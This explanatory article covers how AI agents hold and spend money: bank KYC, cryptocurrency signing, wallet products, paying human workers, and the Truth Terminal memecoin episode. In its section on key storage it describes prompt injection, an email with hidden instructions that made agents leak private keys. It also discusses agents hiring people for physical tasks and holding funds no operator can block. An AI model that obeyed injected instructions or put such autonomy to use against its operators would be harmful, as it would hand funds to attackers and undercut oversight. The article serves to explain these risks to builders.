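# AI agents that hold and spend money, and whether money is what lets them hire people

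## What does it mean for an AI agent to have money, and why would it want to pay people?

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe it as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. That environment may be a web browser or a company's files. Since late 2024 it has increasingly included payment systems, because card networks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges have built products that let an agent buy goods, pay for online services or control a balance. An agent that can pay for a web service may also be able to pay a person to do things in the physical world that software cannot.

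The language model inside an agent produces only text (or something close to it), and the surrounding program acts on that text. The program gives the model a list of available operations, called tools. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search for flights on a given date. The program sends the request to the relevant service and returns the answer to the model, which uses it to write the next request. Many tools are web services that programs access through an application programming interface (API), where a person would use a web page.

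Developers once had to write separate code to connect an AI model to each outside tool or service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, standardizes these connections, so any agent that supports MCP can use the operations a firm describes in that format. Vorniceanu (2026), in a review of agent shopping for the trade publication The Paypers, treats MCP as the technical foundation of many later products. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard all released tools built on it during 2025.

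An agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, gives it tools, accounts and funds, and can usually take them away. Operators and developers also decide how much the agent does without asking. Feng and colleagues argue that this autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's ability, because a very capable agent can be made to consult its user before every step, and a program that can only do arithmetic can run for days with nobody watching. How freely an agent spends money likewise depends mostly on how it is set up, and is poor evidence of how capable the model is.

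An AI agent's tools can act only on what computers already control. An agent can open a door if the lock is online, but it can't carry a box through the doorway. For that it needs a person or a machine that takes commands, such as a robot. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* gives the example of a car insurer's agent that can start a claim after a minor collision but needs somebody to walk round the car and photograph the damage. The driver who does so is a human actuator, a person who performs a physical action at the request of an AI system. (In engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement.) The agent doesn't have to pay the driver, because the driver wants the claim settled.

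Most people an agent might need have no stake in the outcome. A stranger who lives near a jammed vending machine has no reason to clear it, but an offer of $20 gives them one. The agent may want to pay the stranger only because payment is a step in its plan to keep the machine running, and it need not want money for its own sake. People also have practical advantages over robots because they are already nearly everywhere and can drive or climb stairs without new hardware. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 where an agent can book a person through an API or MCP.

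### Bank accounts, cards and cryptocurrency

Payment methods differ in how firmly they tie a payment to an identifiable person, and bank accounts tie it most firmly. Before opening an account, a bank checks the customer's identity, a procedure known as "know your customer" (KYC). US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the bank to first obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, which for a US person is a taxpayer number. If the customer is an individual, the bank must also obtain a date of birth.

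A program has none of these in its own right. The rule defines a customer as a person who opens an account, which includes legal persons such as companies, which the law allows to own property and make contracts. In the text reproduced by the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank supervisors, when an individual opens an account for a body that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the customer is that individual. If a bank treated a program like the club, its customer would be the person who opened the account for it. Using a representative does not avoid the requirement either, because under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, when an agent in the older, legal sense opens an account for another person, the bank must identify that other person.

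An AI agent still depends on the account holder after the account is open. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or the holder's legally recognised agent. An AI agent with a standing permission doesn't fit this requirement well, because the account holder may have agreed to a general purpose and a price range without authorising a particular purchase.

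When someone pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines the charge. The two banks settle the payment afterwards. An agent that uses a card spends from an account or credit line that the issuing bank has opened for somebody else, and that bank can refuse any charge.

Cryptocurrency does not need a bank. It consists of entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and each entry assigns an amount to an address. A secret number called a private key authorises payments from the address. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list two properties that matter for agents: anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification, and transfers are irreversible. A program can therefore open an account by generating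 a key, which takes a fraction of a second. Exchanging the cryptocurrency for ordinary money may still require an identity check.

Most cryptocurrencies swing too much in price for everyday payments, so agents mostly use stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. USDC, for example, is meant to keep the value of the US dollar. A stablecoin's issuer holds reserves to back it. Allen and colleagues note that Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues the rival USDT, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. A stablecoin payment may therefore depend on a company that can block it, even when neither side needs a bank account.

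### Receiving, holding, deciding and owning

An AI agent "having money" can mean that it receives funds, holds them, decides how to spend them, or legally owns them. People with money usually do all four, so it is easy to miss that an agent can do some of these without the others.

An AI agent can easily receive money, since anyone can send cryptocurrency to a published address under its name, whether or not the agent detects the payment. Whoever has the private key can move the money and so has custody of it. That may be the agent, its operator, an exchange, or several of them with copies of the same key.

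Whoever decides how money is spent may be neither its owner nor the holder of the key. A purchasing clerk decides every day how to spend a company's money but owns none of it. An agent may be in the same position, choosing what to buy while its operator keeps the key and signs the payments. Software can also hold a key but have no discretion, because fixed rules determine each payment.

Ownership is a legal relation that requires an owner the law recognises. Holding a key does not make an agent the owner, any more than knowing the code of a safe makes its contents yours. When an AI account called Truth Terminal became rich on paper in 2024, people who spoke of "its" fortune could have meant any of the four. Custody matters most in working out who could have stopped a payment, while ownership matters most in working out who pays the tax or answers for a debt.

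### Four levels of financial autonomy

Financial autonomy is how far an agent can spend money without a person's consent. It covers who decides on spending and who holds the money, but not who owns it. It has four levels.

1. The agent recommends and a person pays. Payments Dive describes a shopper who explains to a chatbot what yoga gear her sister likes, looks through the suggestions and then handles the payment herself.
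2. The agent pays with approval each time. It fills a basket with the week's groceries, enters the address and waits until someone taps "confirm" on a phone.
3. The agent pays within a preset limit. Davidovic and Tourpe mention an agent that watches a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges a refill. With a ceiling of, say, $400 per refill, it needs no confirmation.
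4. The agent controls funds that nobody else can block or recover. Imagine a snack machine whose program takes cryptocurrency and orders its own stock, with a private key of which no person has a copy.

The largest step is from approving each payment to setting a limit in advance, because the person then no longer approves individual payments. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents in commerce, makes its main distinction at the same point. It reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for systems that operate without human approval of each transaction, and calls those that need confirmation "co-pilot systems".

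The strength of a preset limit depends on where it is enforced. A sentence in the agent's instructions ("spend no more than $50") works only as long as the model follows it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard constraints, such as spending caps, approved payees, time windows and a right of revocation, as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software directing the agent misbehaves. Commercial products have moved this way. The agent wallets that the exchange Coinbase announced in February 2026 let users cap spending per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

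Consumer shopping has mostly stayed lower on the scale. Vorniceanu cites the research firm Forrester, which judged in late 2025 that agents did not yet initiate and execute payments without explicit human intervention. Davidovic and Tourpe wrote in April 2026 that people typically still review and finalise purchases. Forrester's judgment was probably fair for consumer shopping, but it looks too sweeping if small payments between programs count, since Coinbase was by then promoting a protocol for them.

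An agent does not have sole control of a stablecoin balance, because the issuer can freeze the tokens, or of any wallet whose key the operator has copied. Even sole control does not make an agent independent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that the program runs on a particular host computer or through an account tied to somebody's identity, and whoever shuts that down disables the agent, whatever its balance. The money would then stay at its address, and nobody could spend it. Allen and colleagues list the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. A wallet automates the agent's transactions, so a person doesn't have to approve each step, but conventional financial systems can offer that too.

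### The claim that money is the gate

Controlling an AI system's access to robots and automated laboratories does little to keep it from acting in the physical world if it can pay a technician to do the same work by hand. By this argument, the limit that matters is the one on its access to money.

Others have already made parts of this argument. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that AI safety activists have often warned that agents could threaten humanity, despite having no bodies, by paying people to work for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues from a legal perspective that an agent that hires people gains human physical capabilities, such as driving cars and moving objects, and so becomes capable of physical crimes. Mehta and Deshkumar add that finding accomplices used to require a slow search on hidden forums or in person, whereas a program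 can now recruit people by sending a request to a marketplace with an API.

Others see lack of money as what holds agents back in general. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) repeats an earlier description of agents' inability to hold and spend currency as a "huge limiting factor", and *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that without financial autonomy agents remain dependent on human sponsors. Coinbase, which sells tools that let agents spend money, says that agents "hit a wall when they need to actually do something that requires money", as quoted by PYMNTS. But its examples are trades and paid web services, which don't require anyone to do physical work, and its complaint is largely about waiting for approval, so it only modestly supports a claim about physical work.

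The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

An AI system cannot get people to do physical work for it unless it can pay them itself. Cases where people acted for an AI system for some other reason, or where somebody else paid them, would be evidence against this claim. A common and repeatable pattern of such cases would refute it, while one odd case would weaken it only slightly.

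An agent with enough money can get physical work done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* relies on something like this claim, since an agent gains a worker's abilities only if the worker takes the job and does what the agent asked. The claim is false if well-funded agents regularly can't find workers, can't tell finished work from a faked photograph, or face an identity check that money can't get them past.

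Money is the binding constraint on what agents get people to do today, meaning that more money would let them get more done, while relaxing any other limit would not. By contrast, couriers are the binding constraint for an agent that has a budget for ten deliveries a day but finds only three willing couriers, each making one delivery. Doubling the budget at the same rate of pay would still yield three deliveries, while five more couriers would yield eight. Higher pay might attract more couriers, however, and then money would matter. Only evidence about how workers respond to pay can settle whether it would, and the answer may change from year to year.

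"Access to money" also depends on how much financial autonomy the agent has. If a person must approve each payment, the agent has to convince that person before it can pay anyone. If the agent can spend up to a preset limit, $100 is enough to pay a stranger to run an errand. Giving the agent sole control matters mainly when the operator wants the payments to stop.

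## How can a program hold and spend cryptocurrency?

A program can hold cryptocurrency if it can use a private key. The coins stay on the blockchain, and a wallet is software that stores or can access the key and uses it to authorise payments.

On Ethereum and the many networks that copy its design, the private key is a whole number *d* that software picks at random from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The software multiplies *G*, a fixed point on a particular curve, by *d* to get the public key, *Q* = *d* × *G*. This takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *Q* to *d*. The software then turns *Q* into the address by hashing, which scrambles data into a short string that nobody can unscramble. The holder can safely publish the address because it doesn't reveal the private key.

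To make a payment, the program writes a transaction that states the recipient, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a serial number, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. It hashes the transaction into a number *z* and picks a random one-time number *k*. It takes *r*, the horizontal coordinate of the point *k* × *G*, and calculates:

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

All this arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large prime number, as hours wrap round at twelve. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. The computers that maintain the ledger don't have *d*, but they can calculate (*z*/*s*) × *G* + (*r*/*s*) × *Q*. If the signer used the right key, this sum equals *k* × *G*, so its horizontal coordinate matches *r*. If someone changes the amount after signing, *z* changes and the check fails.

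The check uses the transaction, the signature and the public key. None of them contains a name or a date of birth, or shows whether a person or a script signed the transaction. Unlike a bank, a blockchain needs only proof that somebody or something used the private key *d*. Solana, another large network, uses a different signature formula with the same result.

If the signature is valid, the network's computers check that the address has enough money. One of them then adds the transaction to a new block of entries, and the others copy the block. As the network adds more blocks after that one, reversing the transaction soon becomes impractical.

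Unlike the native currency of these networks, USDC exists in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that every computer maintaining the network runs with the same result. The USDC contract keeps a table of balances, and a transfer subtracts from the sender's balance and adds to the recipient's. The network charges a fee, called gas, for running the contract. Gas is paid in the network's native currency, which is ether on Ethereum, so an agent there with 1,000 USDC and no ether can't transfer any of its USDC unless somebody else pays the gas.

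### Where the key lies

Anyone who can get a transaction signed with the key can spend the money. The arrangements in use differ in where the key is kept and what has to happen before a transaction is signed. The table omits the stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens, which applies to all five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can stop a payment | Who can recover the funds | Level of financial autonomy |
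|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator holds the key | The operator; the agent only drafts payments | The operator, by not signing | The operator, from a backup of the key | 1 or 2 |
| The key lies in the agent's own software | The agent, the operator and anyone who copies the key | Nobody, once the agent has signed and sent it | Anyone with a copy of the key, while money remains | 3, if the operator limits the balance |
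| A provider holds the key in protected hardware and signs on request | The agent, within limits; the user, through a login | The provider, by refusing to sign; the user, by tightening the limits | The user, by regaining the login | 3 |
| A smart-contract account enforces rules on the chain | The agent, within the rules; the owner's key | The contract, automatically; the owner, by revoking the agent's permission | Whoever controls the owner's key | 3, or 4 if the contract has no owner |
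| Sealed hardware generates the key and nobody can read it | Only the program inside | Nobody, short of switching off the machine first | Nobody, unless the program contains a rule for it | 4 |

The easiest method for developers is to save the key in a settings file that the agent's program loads when it starts. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) calls this the dominant pattern but warns that any tool the agent can call can read the same files as the agent. An attacker can therefore steal the key without breaking any cryptography, by sending the agent an email with hidden instructions that the model may follow when it reads them. This is known as prompt injection. The paper reports that an email of this kind extracted private keys in under five minutes during the security crisis in January and February 2026 at OpenClaw, a framework for running agents.

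Asking the model to make up a key in conversation is even worse, because anyone who can read the agent's history can take the money. Base's *Wallet setup*, a guide from the blockchain network that Coinbase started, warns that the key then appears in the conversation, where other software may log or leak it.

The operator can normally read the same files, so this arrangement falls short of the fourth level of financial autonomy. But the operator can't enforce a spending cap, because the agent can sign any transaction. The operator can instead limit spending by keeping the balance small. If the wallet holds 50 USDC, an email with injected instructions can't make the agent spend 60.

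A special-purpose chip can keep the key out of the agent's reach. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* proposes generating the key inside such a chip, which returns signatures but never the key. This prevents theft of the key, but a hijacked agent can still have the chip sign a payment to the attacker, so each request needs a separate check before the chip signs it.

Wallet providers combine secure hardware with policy checks. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* explains that protection matters most when the agent runs on rented machines. Large models need a lot of computing power, so the agent may have to run on a remote server that an attacker could take over, and the money should stay safe even then. Providers put the key in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer whose memory even the machine's administrators can't read.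 According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of the field, the provider Turnkey generates keys and signs inside this hardware, and checks each request against a policy before signing. The provider can change the policy faster than anyone could change rules on a blockchain. MetaMask, best known for its wallet for people, offers agents a similar arrangement.

AWS, whose hardware Coinbase uses, warns that a third party with full control may deny service, and that the customer may lose funds if attackers compromise the third party. The protected hardware greatly reduces the danger of theft because the provider's own staff can't read the key. It does little to prevent denial of service, since the customer can't get signatures if the provider goes offline or closes the account.

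A smart-contract account avoids this dependence by putting the rules on the blockchain. The address belongs to a contract, which might let the agent's key send up to 100 USDC a week to five named addresses and let the owner's key change those terms. Every computer on the network runs the same check, so someone who steals the agent's key can spend only what the rules allow. Safe, a well-known contract account, has add-on modules and guards for this purpose, according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. However, a mistake in the contract's code can put the money at risk, and changing a rule takes a blockchain transaction.

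Ethernal's *The Agent That Owns Itself* describes a 2023 standard that gives a unique token, of the kind people trade as digital collectibles, its own contract account. Whoever holds the token controls everything in the account, so an owner who sells the token also hands over the agent's money.

When no human holds the key, the agent uses the same protected hardware as the providers, but no person can log in to request signatures. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* presents TEE_HEE, an agent with an X account and an Ethereum address. The developers placed the account's master credentials and the private key inside secure hardware, aiming to prove that only the agent controls them. Outsiders can test such a claim through remote attestation, in which the hardware issues a signed statement identifying the code it is running, and anyone with the source code can check whether the two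 match.

*The Future of Crypto x AI*, published by Oasis, which sells this kind of infrastructure, says it is certain that only the code inside the chip can access such a wallet. That claim seems too strong. The guarantee holds only if the chip's maker can be trusted and the code has no back door, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier chips of this type. It also protects only the key, so people may still persuade the agent to make a payment by writing to it.

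An outsider can recognise a smart-contract account because its code is visible on the blockchain. But an ordinary address looks the same whether its key is kept in a person's drawer, a settings file or sealed hardware. A claim that an AI system alone controls a wallet therefore needs evidence from outside the blockchain, such as an attestation.

### Coinbase, Circle and OwlPay

Coinbase has sold wallets for agents in two forms. The first, AgentKit, launched before February 2025 and is a toolkit that developers build into an agent. According to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*, an agent can initially look up the wallet's details, check its balance and transfer assets, and developers can add other operations. By default, Coinbase keeps the wallet's private key in protected hardware. Developers can instead choose a Solana wallet whose private key the program loads from its own settings, so knowing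 that an agent uses AgentKit isn't enough to tell who has custody.

On 11 February 2026 Coinbase added Agentic Wallets, a ready-made wallet for any agent. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) presents the wallet's spending caps per session and per transaction as a replacement for human approval. Within these caps, the agent can, without further consent, send money, trade tokens and pay for web services through x402, a protocol for automatic payments. This moves an agent from the second level of financial autonomy to the third.

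In Coinbase's *Security*, the company sets out what happens when a program asks for a payment:

1. The program sends the request with a credential that proves its right to use the wallet.
2. Coinbase validates the request and passes it to the protected hardware through the only channel in or out.
3. The hardware checks the credential's signature, decrypts the private key and signs the transaction.
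4. The signed transaction goes back out, while the unencrypted key stays inside.

Coinbase also screens every transfer against the US government's sanctions list and blocks a payment to a listed address before it reaches the blockchain.

The credential is itself a private key, so an attacker who steals it can request signatures. However, a developer can delete a stolen credential and create a new one, whereas nobody can cancel the private key of an ordinary blockchain address. If that key is stolen, the only remedy is to move the money before the thief does.

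Logging in to Agentic Wallets takes an email address and a six-digit code that Coinbase sends to it. Coinbase's *Quickstart* lists no other identification needed to open a wallet. Whoever controls the mailbox, which may be the agent, therefore controls the wallet. Coinbase's *authenticate wallet*, a file of instructions for agents, says that an agent with access to email can complete the login itself, and that otherwise it should ask its human for the address and code. In the version of the wallet that connects through MCP, the user sets the caps in the wallet's own window, and the agent can't change them, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. The caps offer less protection if the agent can sign in to that window as the user.

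Coinbase calls the product non-custodial because the user signs in by email and Coinbase can't take the money. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent" but also says the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. Both descriptions can be true, but Coinbase normally has to cooperate in each payment. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* also advertises key export for its developer wallets. A developer who exports the key can spend without Coinbase, and presumably without its spending limits, which Coinbase checks before it signs.

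Circle launched its Agent Stack on 11 May 2026 with five parts: wallets, a marketplace where agents find online services, a command-line program, a system for very small payments, and instruction files for AI coding tools (Circle, 2026). Unlike Coinbase's wallet, Circle's splits the signing power into two shares, both of which are needed for every signature. A technique called multi-party computation lets the shares produce one signature without anyone assembling the full key. Circle can't move the money without the user's involvement, but it can refuse to take part in a payment. The agent never sees either share.

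Circle's spending rules are more detailed than Coinbase's two caps. A user who sets a custom limit must set four amounts (per transaction, per day, per week and per month), none larger than the next, and can add lists of approved or blocked addresses. Without a custom limit, Circle allows the wallet 100 USDC a month. Changing a rule requires a new code from the user's email. Circle applies these rules only to requests that pass through its own service, so if the agent has already given a contract permission to draw on its balance, that contract can do so without being checked against the rules. In its launch notice, Circle also warns that agents may make payments without real-time human review, and it makes the user solely responsible for using the tools.

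OwlPay Agent Wallet, which the payments company OwlTing launched in May 2026, keeps the key on the user's computer. Setting it up produces a seed phrase, twelve ordinary words from which software can regenerate the keys for Solana, Stellar and Ethereum-type networks. The *OwlPay Agent Wallet Tutorial* (2026) tells users to run this step themselves in a terminal window, so that the phrase never passes through an AI conversation. When the agent starts a payment, OwlTing's server drafts the transaction and the user's computer signs it. The agent shows a preview with the network, both addresses, the amount and the fee, and OwlTing submits the transaction only after the user confirms by email.

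The wallet requires approval for each payment, which is the second level of financial autonomy, though the publicity suggests more autonomy than that. The Paypers reported at the launch that the wallet lets an assistant execute payments without manual intervention. OwlTing's *AI Agent Wallets Explained* (2026) compares an agent wallet to a motorway toll transponder, which charges the driver at each gate without asking, but its FAQ states that every transaction needs email authorisation. The comparison fits the Coinbase and Circle wallets better.

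Keeping the key on the user's own computer also changes who can recover the money. A Coinbase user can replace a lost credential, but if an OwlPay user loses both the computer and every copy of the seed phrase, the funds are lost permanently and OwlTing can't recover them. The company's phone app can store an encrypted backup. Anyone who copies the phrase can load it into different wallet software and spend the money without the email step, because OwlTing's program enforces that step, not the blockchain.

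### Sending 25 USDC to a worker abroad

Suppose an agent has hired someone in Nairobi to photograph a shopfront and owes her 25 USDC. The agent's operator bought the USDC earlier. The agent uses a Coinbase Agentic Wallet on Base, the wallet's default network. Base's native currency is ether, as on Ethereum.

The worker sends the agent her address and names the network, because an Ethereum-type address looks the same on Ethereum, Base and Polygon, and some exchanges won't credit a deposit that arrives on the wrong one. The agent then runs a one-line command with the amount and the address. Coinbase's software compares the 25 USDC with the operator's spending caps. The *FAQ*'s example caps, 5 cents per payment and $5 per session, suit web requests. An operator who had chosen them would have to raise them before the agent could pay the worker. Circle's default cap of 100 USDC a month would cover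 four such jobs.

If the amount is within the caps and the address isn't on the sanctions list, the protected hardware signs and the transaction goes to the network. In a post about its system for small payments, Circle (2026) gives average base fees for 2025, from which the cost of the transfer follows:

| Network | Average base fee in 2025 | Share of a 25 USDC payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.537 | 2.1% |
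| Base | $0.0045 | 0.02% |
| Solana | $0.001 | 0.004% |

Fees rise when the network is busy, and the figures leave out the priority fee that senders usually add to get their transactions into a block sooner. The agent in this example pays no gas fee because Coinbase covers it. Circle does the same for its agent wallets, but it caps the subsidy and may change it. On Base or Solana, the fee would be trivial even without a subsidy.

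The worker should see the money within a few seconds, because Base adds a block about every two seconds. Coinbase describes payments of this kind as instant. Few people would wait longer to be sure of $25, but a cautious recipient of a large sum might wait some minutes, until Ethereum, where Base stores its records, has made the entry practically impossible to undo.

After that the agent can't get the money back by itself. Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, advises operators to keep a kill switch for their agents because a settled USDC transfer can't be reversed. If the photograph shows the wrong shop, the agent can ask the worker for a refund, but that would be a new payment that only she can sign. If the agent sent the 25 USDC to a mistyped address that nobody has the key to, the money is lost. OwlPay has a command that checks whether an address has the right format for a network, but it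 can't show whose address it is.

The worker now has 25 USDC, but she probably needs Kenyan shillings to pay her rent. If the USDC is in her own wallet, she needs a little ether to pay the gas for moving it, unless the wallet's maker covers that. She could have avoided this problem by giving the agent a deposit address at a cryptocurrency exchange. Either way, to get local money she would typically open an account with an exchange or cash-out service that operates in her country, pass its identity check, sell the USDC there, and withdraw the proceeds to a bank account, a mobile-money account or a cash counter.

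OwlTing's agent wallet requires an identity check from anyone who buys or sells cryptocurrency, but not from users who only send and receive it. For its phone wallet, OwlTing (2025) lists bank transfers, gift cards and cash-out at MoneyGram counters as ways to use USDC. The bank transfers and MoneyGram cash-outs convert USDC to US dollars, so a worker in Kenya might then have to exchange the dollars for shillings.

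Cash-out charges vary by country and service, and a fixed charge takes a larger share of a small payment. A $2 charge would take 8% of the worker's pay and be more than 400 times the Base network fee. She could convert several payments together so that a fixed charge applies only once, but she would have to wait for her money. A worker who can't pass an identity check can still receive the 25 USDC. She can save it, spend it with someone who accepts it, or sell it privately for cash, usually at whatever price the buyer offers.

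## What happened when Truth Terminal was given money?

Truth Terminal is an account on X whose posts come from a language model that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, trained in 2024. It received about $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024, 19 months before Coinbase launched its ready-made wallet for agents. By January 2025, strangers had sent it tokens with a listed value of tens of millions of dollars. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* treats it as the most famous case of an AI agent with cryptocurrency.

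### From two chatbots to an account on X

Ayrey launched a side project called Infinite Backrooms on 19 March 2024, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* (2024). It was a website of automated conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires in 2025 that he had given one copy prompts full of ideas about consciousness, while the other pretended to be a computer. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture that early web users shared to shock one another. Ayrey wrote this up in April as a mock research paper with Claude as co-author.

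Ayrey then fine-tuned a model of his own, which means he trained an existing model further on a smaller collection of texts. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* identifies the existing model as Llama, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the added training data at 500 megabytes. Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly. But an error in his code filled the training data with moments when something he said had made Claude refuse a request, and the model came out crude, funny and fixated on goatse.

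Blockworks dates the model's X account to 17 June 2024, though Ayrey remembered it starting in July. The posts soon included a list of needs, such as its own servers and a "laboratory of existential hope" in a forest.

### Andreessen's bitcoin

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. On 8 and 9 July 2024 he joked with it publicly, then discussed a grant. The model's posts included requests for a new processor, further training and "financial security", and Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin.

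The idea of the bot launching its own token probably came before this funding, although Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, say the funding sparked that ambition. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* quotes a pitch to Andreessen for a token that only people who had engaged with the account could buy, and International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists a token launch among the projects the grant was meant to support.

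The model could ask for money but had no wallet to receive it. According to MDZ, when Andreessen asked for an address, the model made one up, and Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. MDZ adds that bitcoin sent to the invented address would have been lost forever. More likely, Andreessen's software would have rejected the address, because bitcoin addresses contain check characters that a made-up one almost never gets right. Either way, the grant would have failed without a person. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* also reports that it was the developer who announced that a wallet was ready.

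Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of an independent AI for a social media audience. The Information similarly describes the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. That reading is right about who could spend the bitcoin. But Andreessen was drawn to the account by its jokes, and there's no sign that he would have given an unknown web designer $50,000 without them.

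### The GOAT memecoin

The grant made cryptocurrency traders interested in the account. Some replied to its posts for weeks, hoping to qualify for an official token, and hundreds of others tried to get it to promote their own tokens. Meanwhile, the model was posting about a new species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus" and posting that it would keep writing about the species until the species existed.

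On 10 October 2024 an anonymous user used the name to create a memecoin, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a token on the Solana network and offer it for trading. The account endorsed it, and the price rose sharply. GOAT's market capitalisation (the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence) passed $150 million by the following Monday and $225 million a day later, according to Protos. The paper *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it exceeded $500 million in little more than a week. Pirate Wires gives a peak of $1.3 billion.

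People sent some of the new tokens to the account's wallet as gifts. The early reports of its value differ widely but mostly fit together once the price of GOAT is taken into account:

- The blog Am I Stronger Yet? repeated a figure of about $300,000 in GOAT when the market capitalisation was $150 million.
- Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported more than $500,000 in all cryptocurrency at just under $300 million.
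- IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, counted 1.93 million GOAT worth over $832,000 at more than $400 million.

The last of these works out at 43 cents a token and implies that about a billion tokens exist, so the wallet held roughly 0.2% of them. At the $1.3 billion peak, the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT would have had a listed value of $2.5 million, so any valuation of the wallet in the tens of millions must come mostly from other tokens.

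Fans and scammers made thousands of memecoins in Truth Terminal's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping that the publicity would push up the price of the rest. This worked for Fartcoin, whose name came from the model's posts and whose market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Most of the others never came near that, so a link to a famous AI account was not enough to make a token valuable. Blockworks suggests that GOAT did well because buyers could tell themselves that AI agents had spent months making it, unlike the millions of other memecoins on Solana.

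### What the model did and what people did

The model wrote the posts, and Blockworks reported in October 2024 that Ayrey approved them before they went out. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the account's freedom to post as "limited autonomy", and Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that there were things he didn't let it tweet. The Information says that the bot promoted GOAT without any prompting from him. These reports can all be true, because the model may have produced the endorsement on its own and Ayrey may have let it through.

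Ayrey's approval of the account's posts mattered because he also held GOAT. Together, he and the account held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts. If the account's share was 0.2%, Ayrey had about a million tokens whose price depended partly on posts he could hold back. Protos points out that any legal duties attached to promoting a financial product would fall on him.

Neither Ayrey nor the model created GOAT, and outside traders set its price. Outsiders also learned to steer the model. It once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its exchanges about cryptocurrency.

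Ayrey controlled the money as well. He wrote on X that the wallet was "managed by me and will be transferred to a legal entity", as quoted by IQ.wiki. The entity he had in mind was a trust. MDZ says that he connected the bitcoin wallet to the AI's system in July. This could mean anything from telling the model the wallet's address to letting it sign payments, but his statement makes the first more likely. He could also change the model's code or shut it down.

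Truth Terminal was at the first level of the financial autonomy scale, where the agent recommends and a person pays, although headlines about an AI millionaire suggested it was at the fourth. Its account could attract money by being entertaining, which is a fairly new ability for software, but there's no good evidence that the model could move any of that money.

### Why the fortune was mostly on paper

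A wallet tracker values a holding by multiplying the number of tokens by the price in the last trade, even if that trade was for only $50. Somebody who wants to sell a few million dollars' worth of a memecoin may not find enough buyers.

Many tokens trade against a pool, a smart contract that holds a stock of the token and a stock of dollars (in practice a stablecoin or the network's own currency). In the most common design, the contract sets the price so that the two stocks multiplied together always give the same number. If the pool has *x* tokens and *y* dollars, the price is *y*/*x*. A seller who puts in *n* tokens receives:

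*y* × *n* / (*x* + *n*)

The paper value of those tokens was *n* × *y*/*x*, so the seller gets the fraction *x*/(*x* + *n*) of it. The sale multiplies the price by the square of that fraction.

Take an imaginary memecoin with a billion tokens at 40 cents each, for a market capitalisation of $400 million. Its pool holds 10 million tokens and $4 million. Leaving out fees, this is what sales of different sizes would bring in:

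| Tokens sold | Paper value | Money received | Share of paper value | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $40,000 | $39,600 | 99% | 2% |
| 1 million | $400,000 | $364,000 | 91% | 17% |
| 5 million | $2 million | $1.33 million | 67% | 56% |
| 40 million | $16 million | $3.2 million | 20% | 96% |

No one could take out more than the $4 million in the pool, which is 1% of the market capitalisation. Selling 5 million tokens brings in $1.33 million and reduces the market capitalisation by about $222 million.

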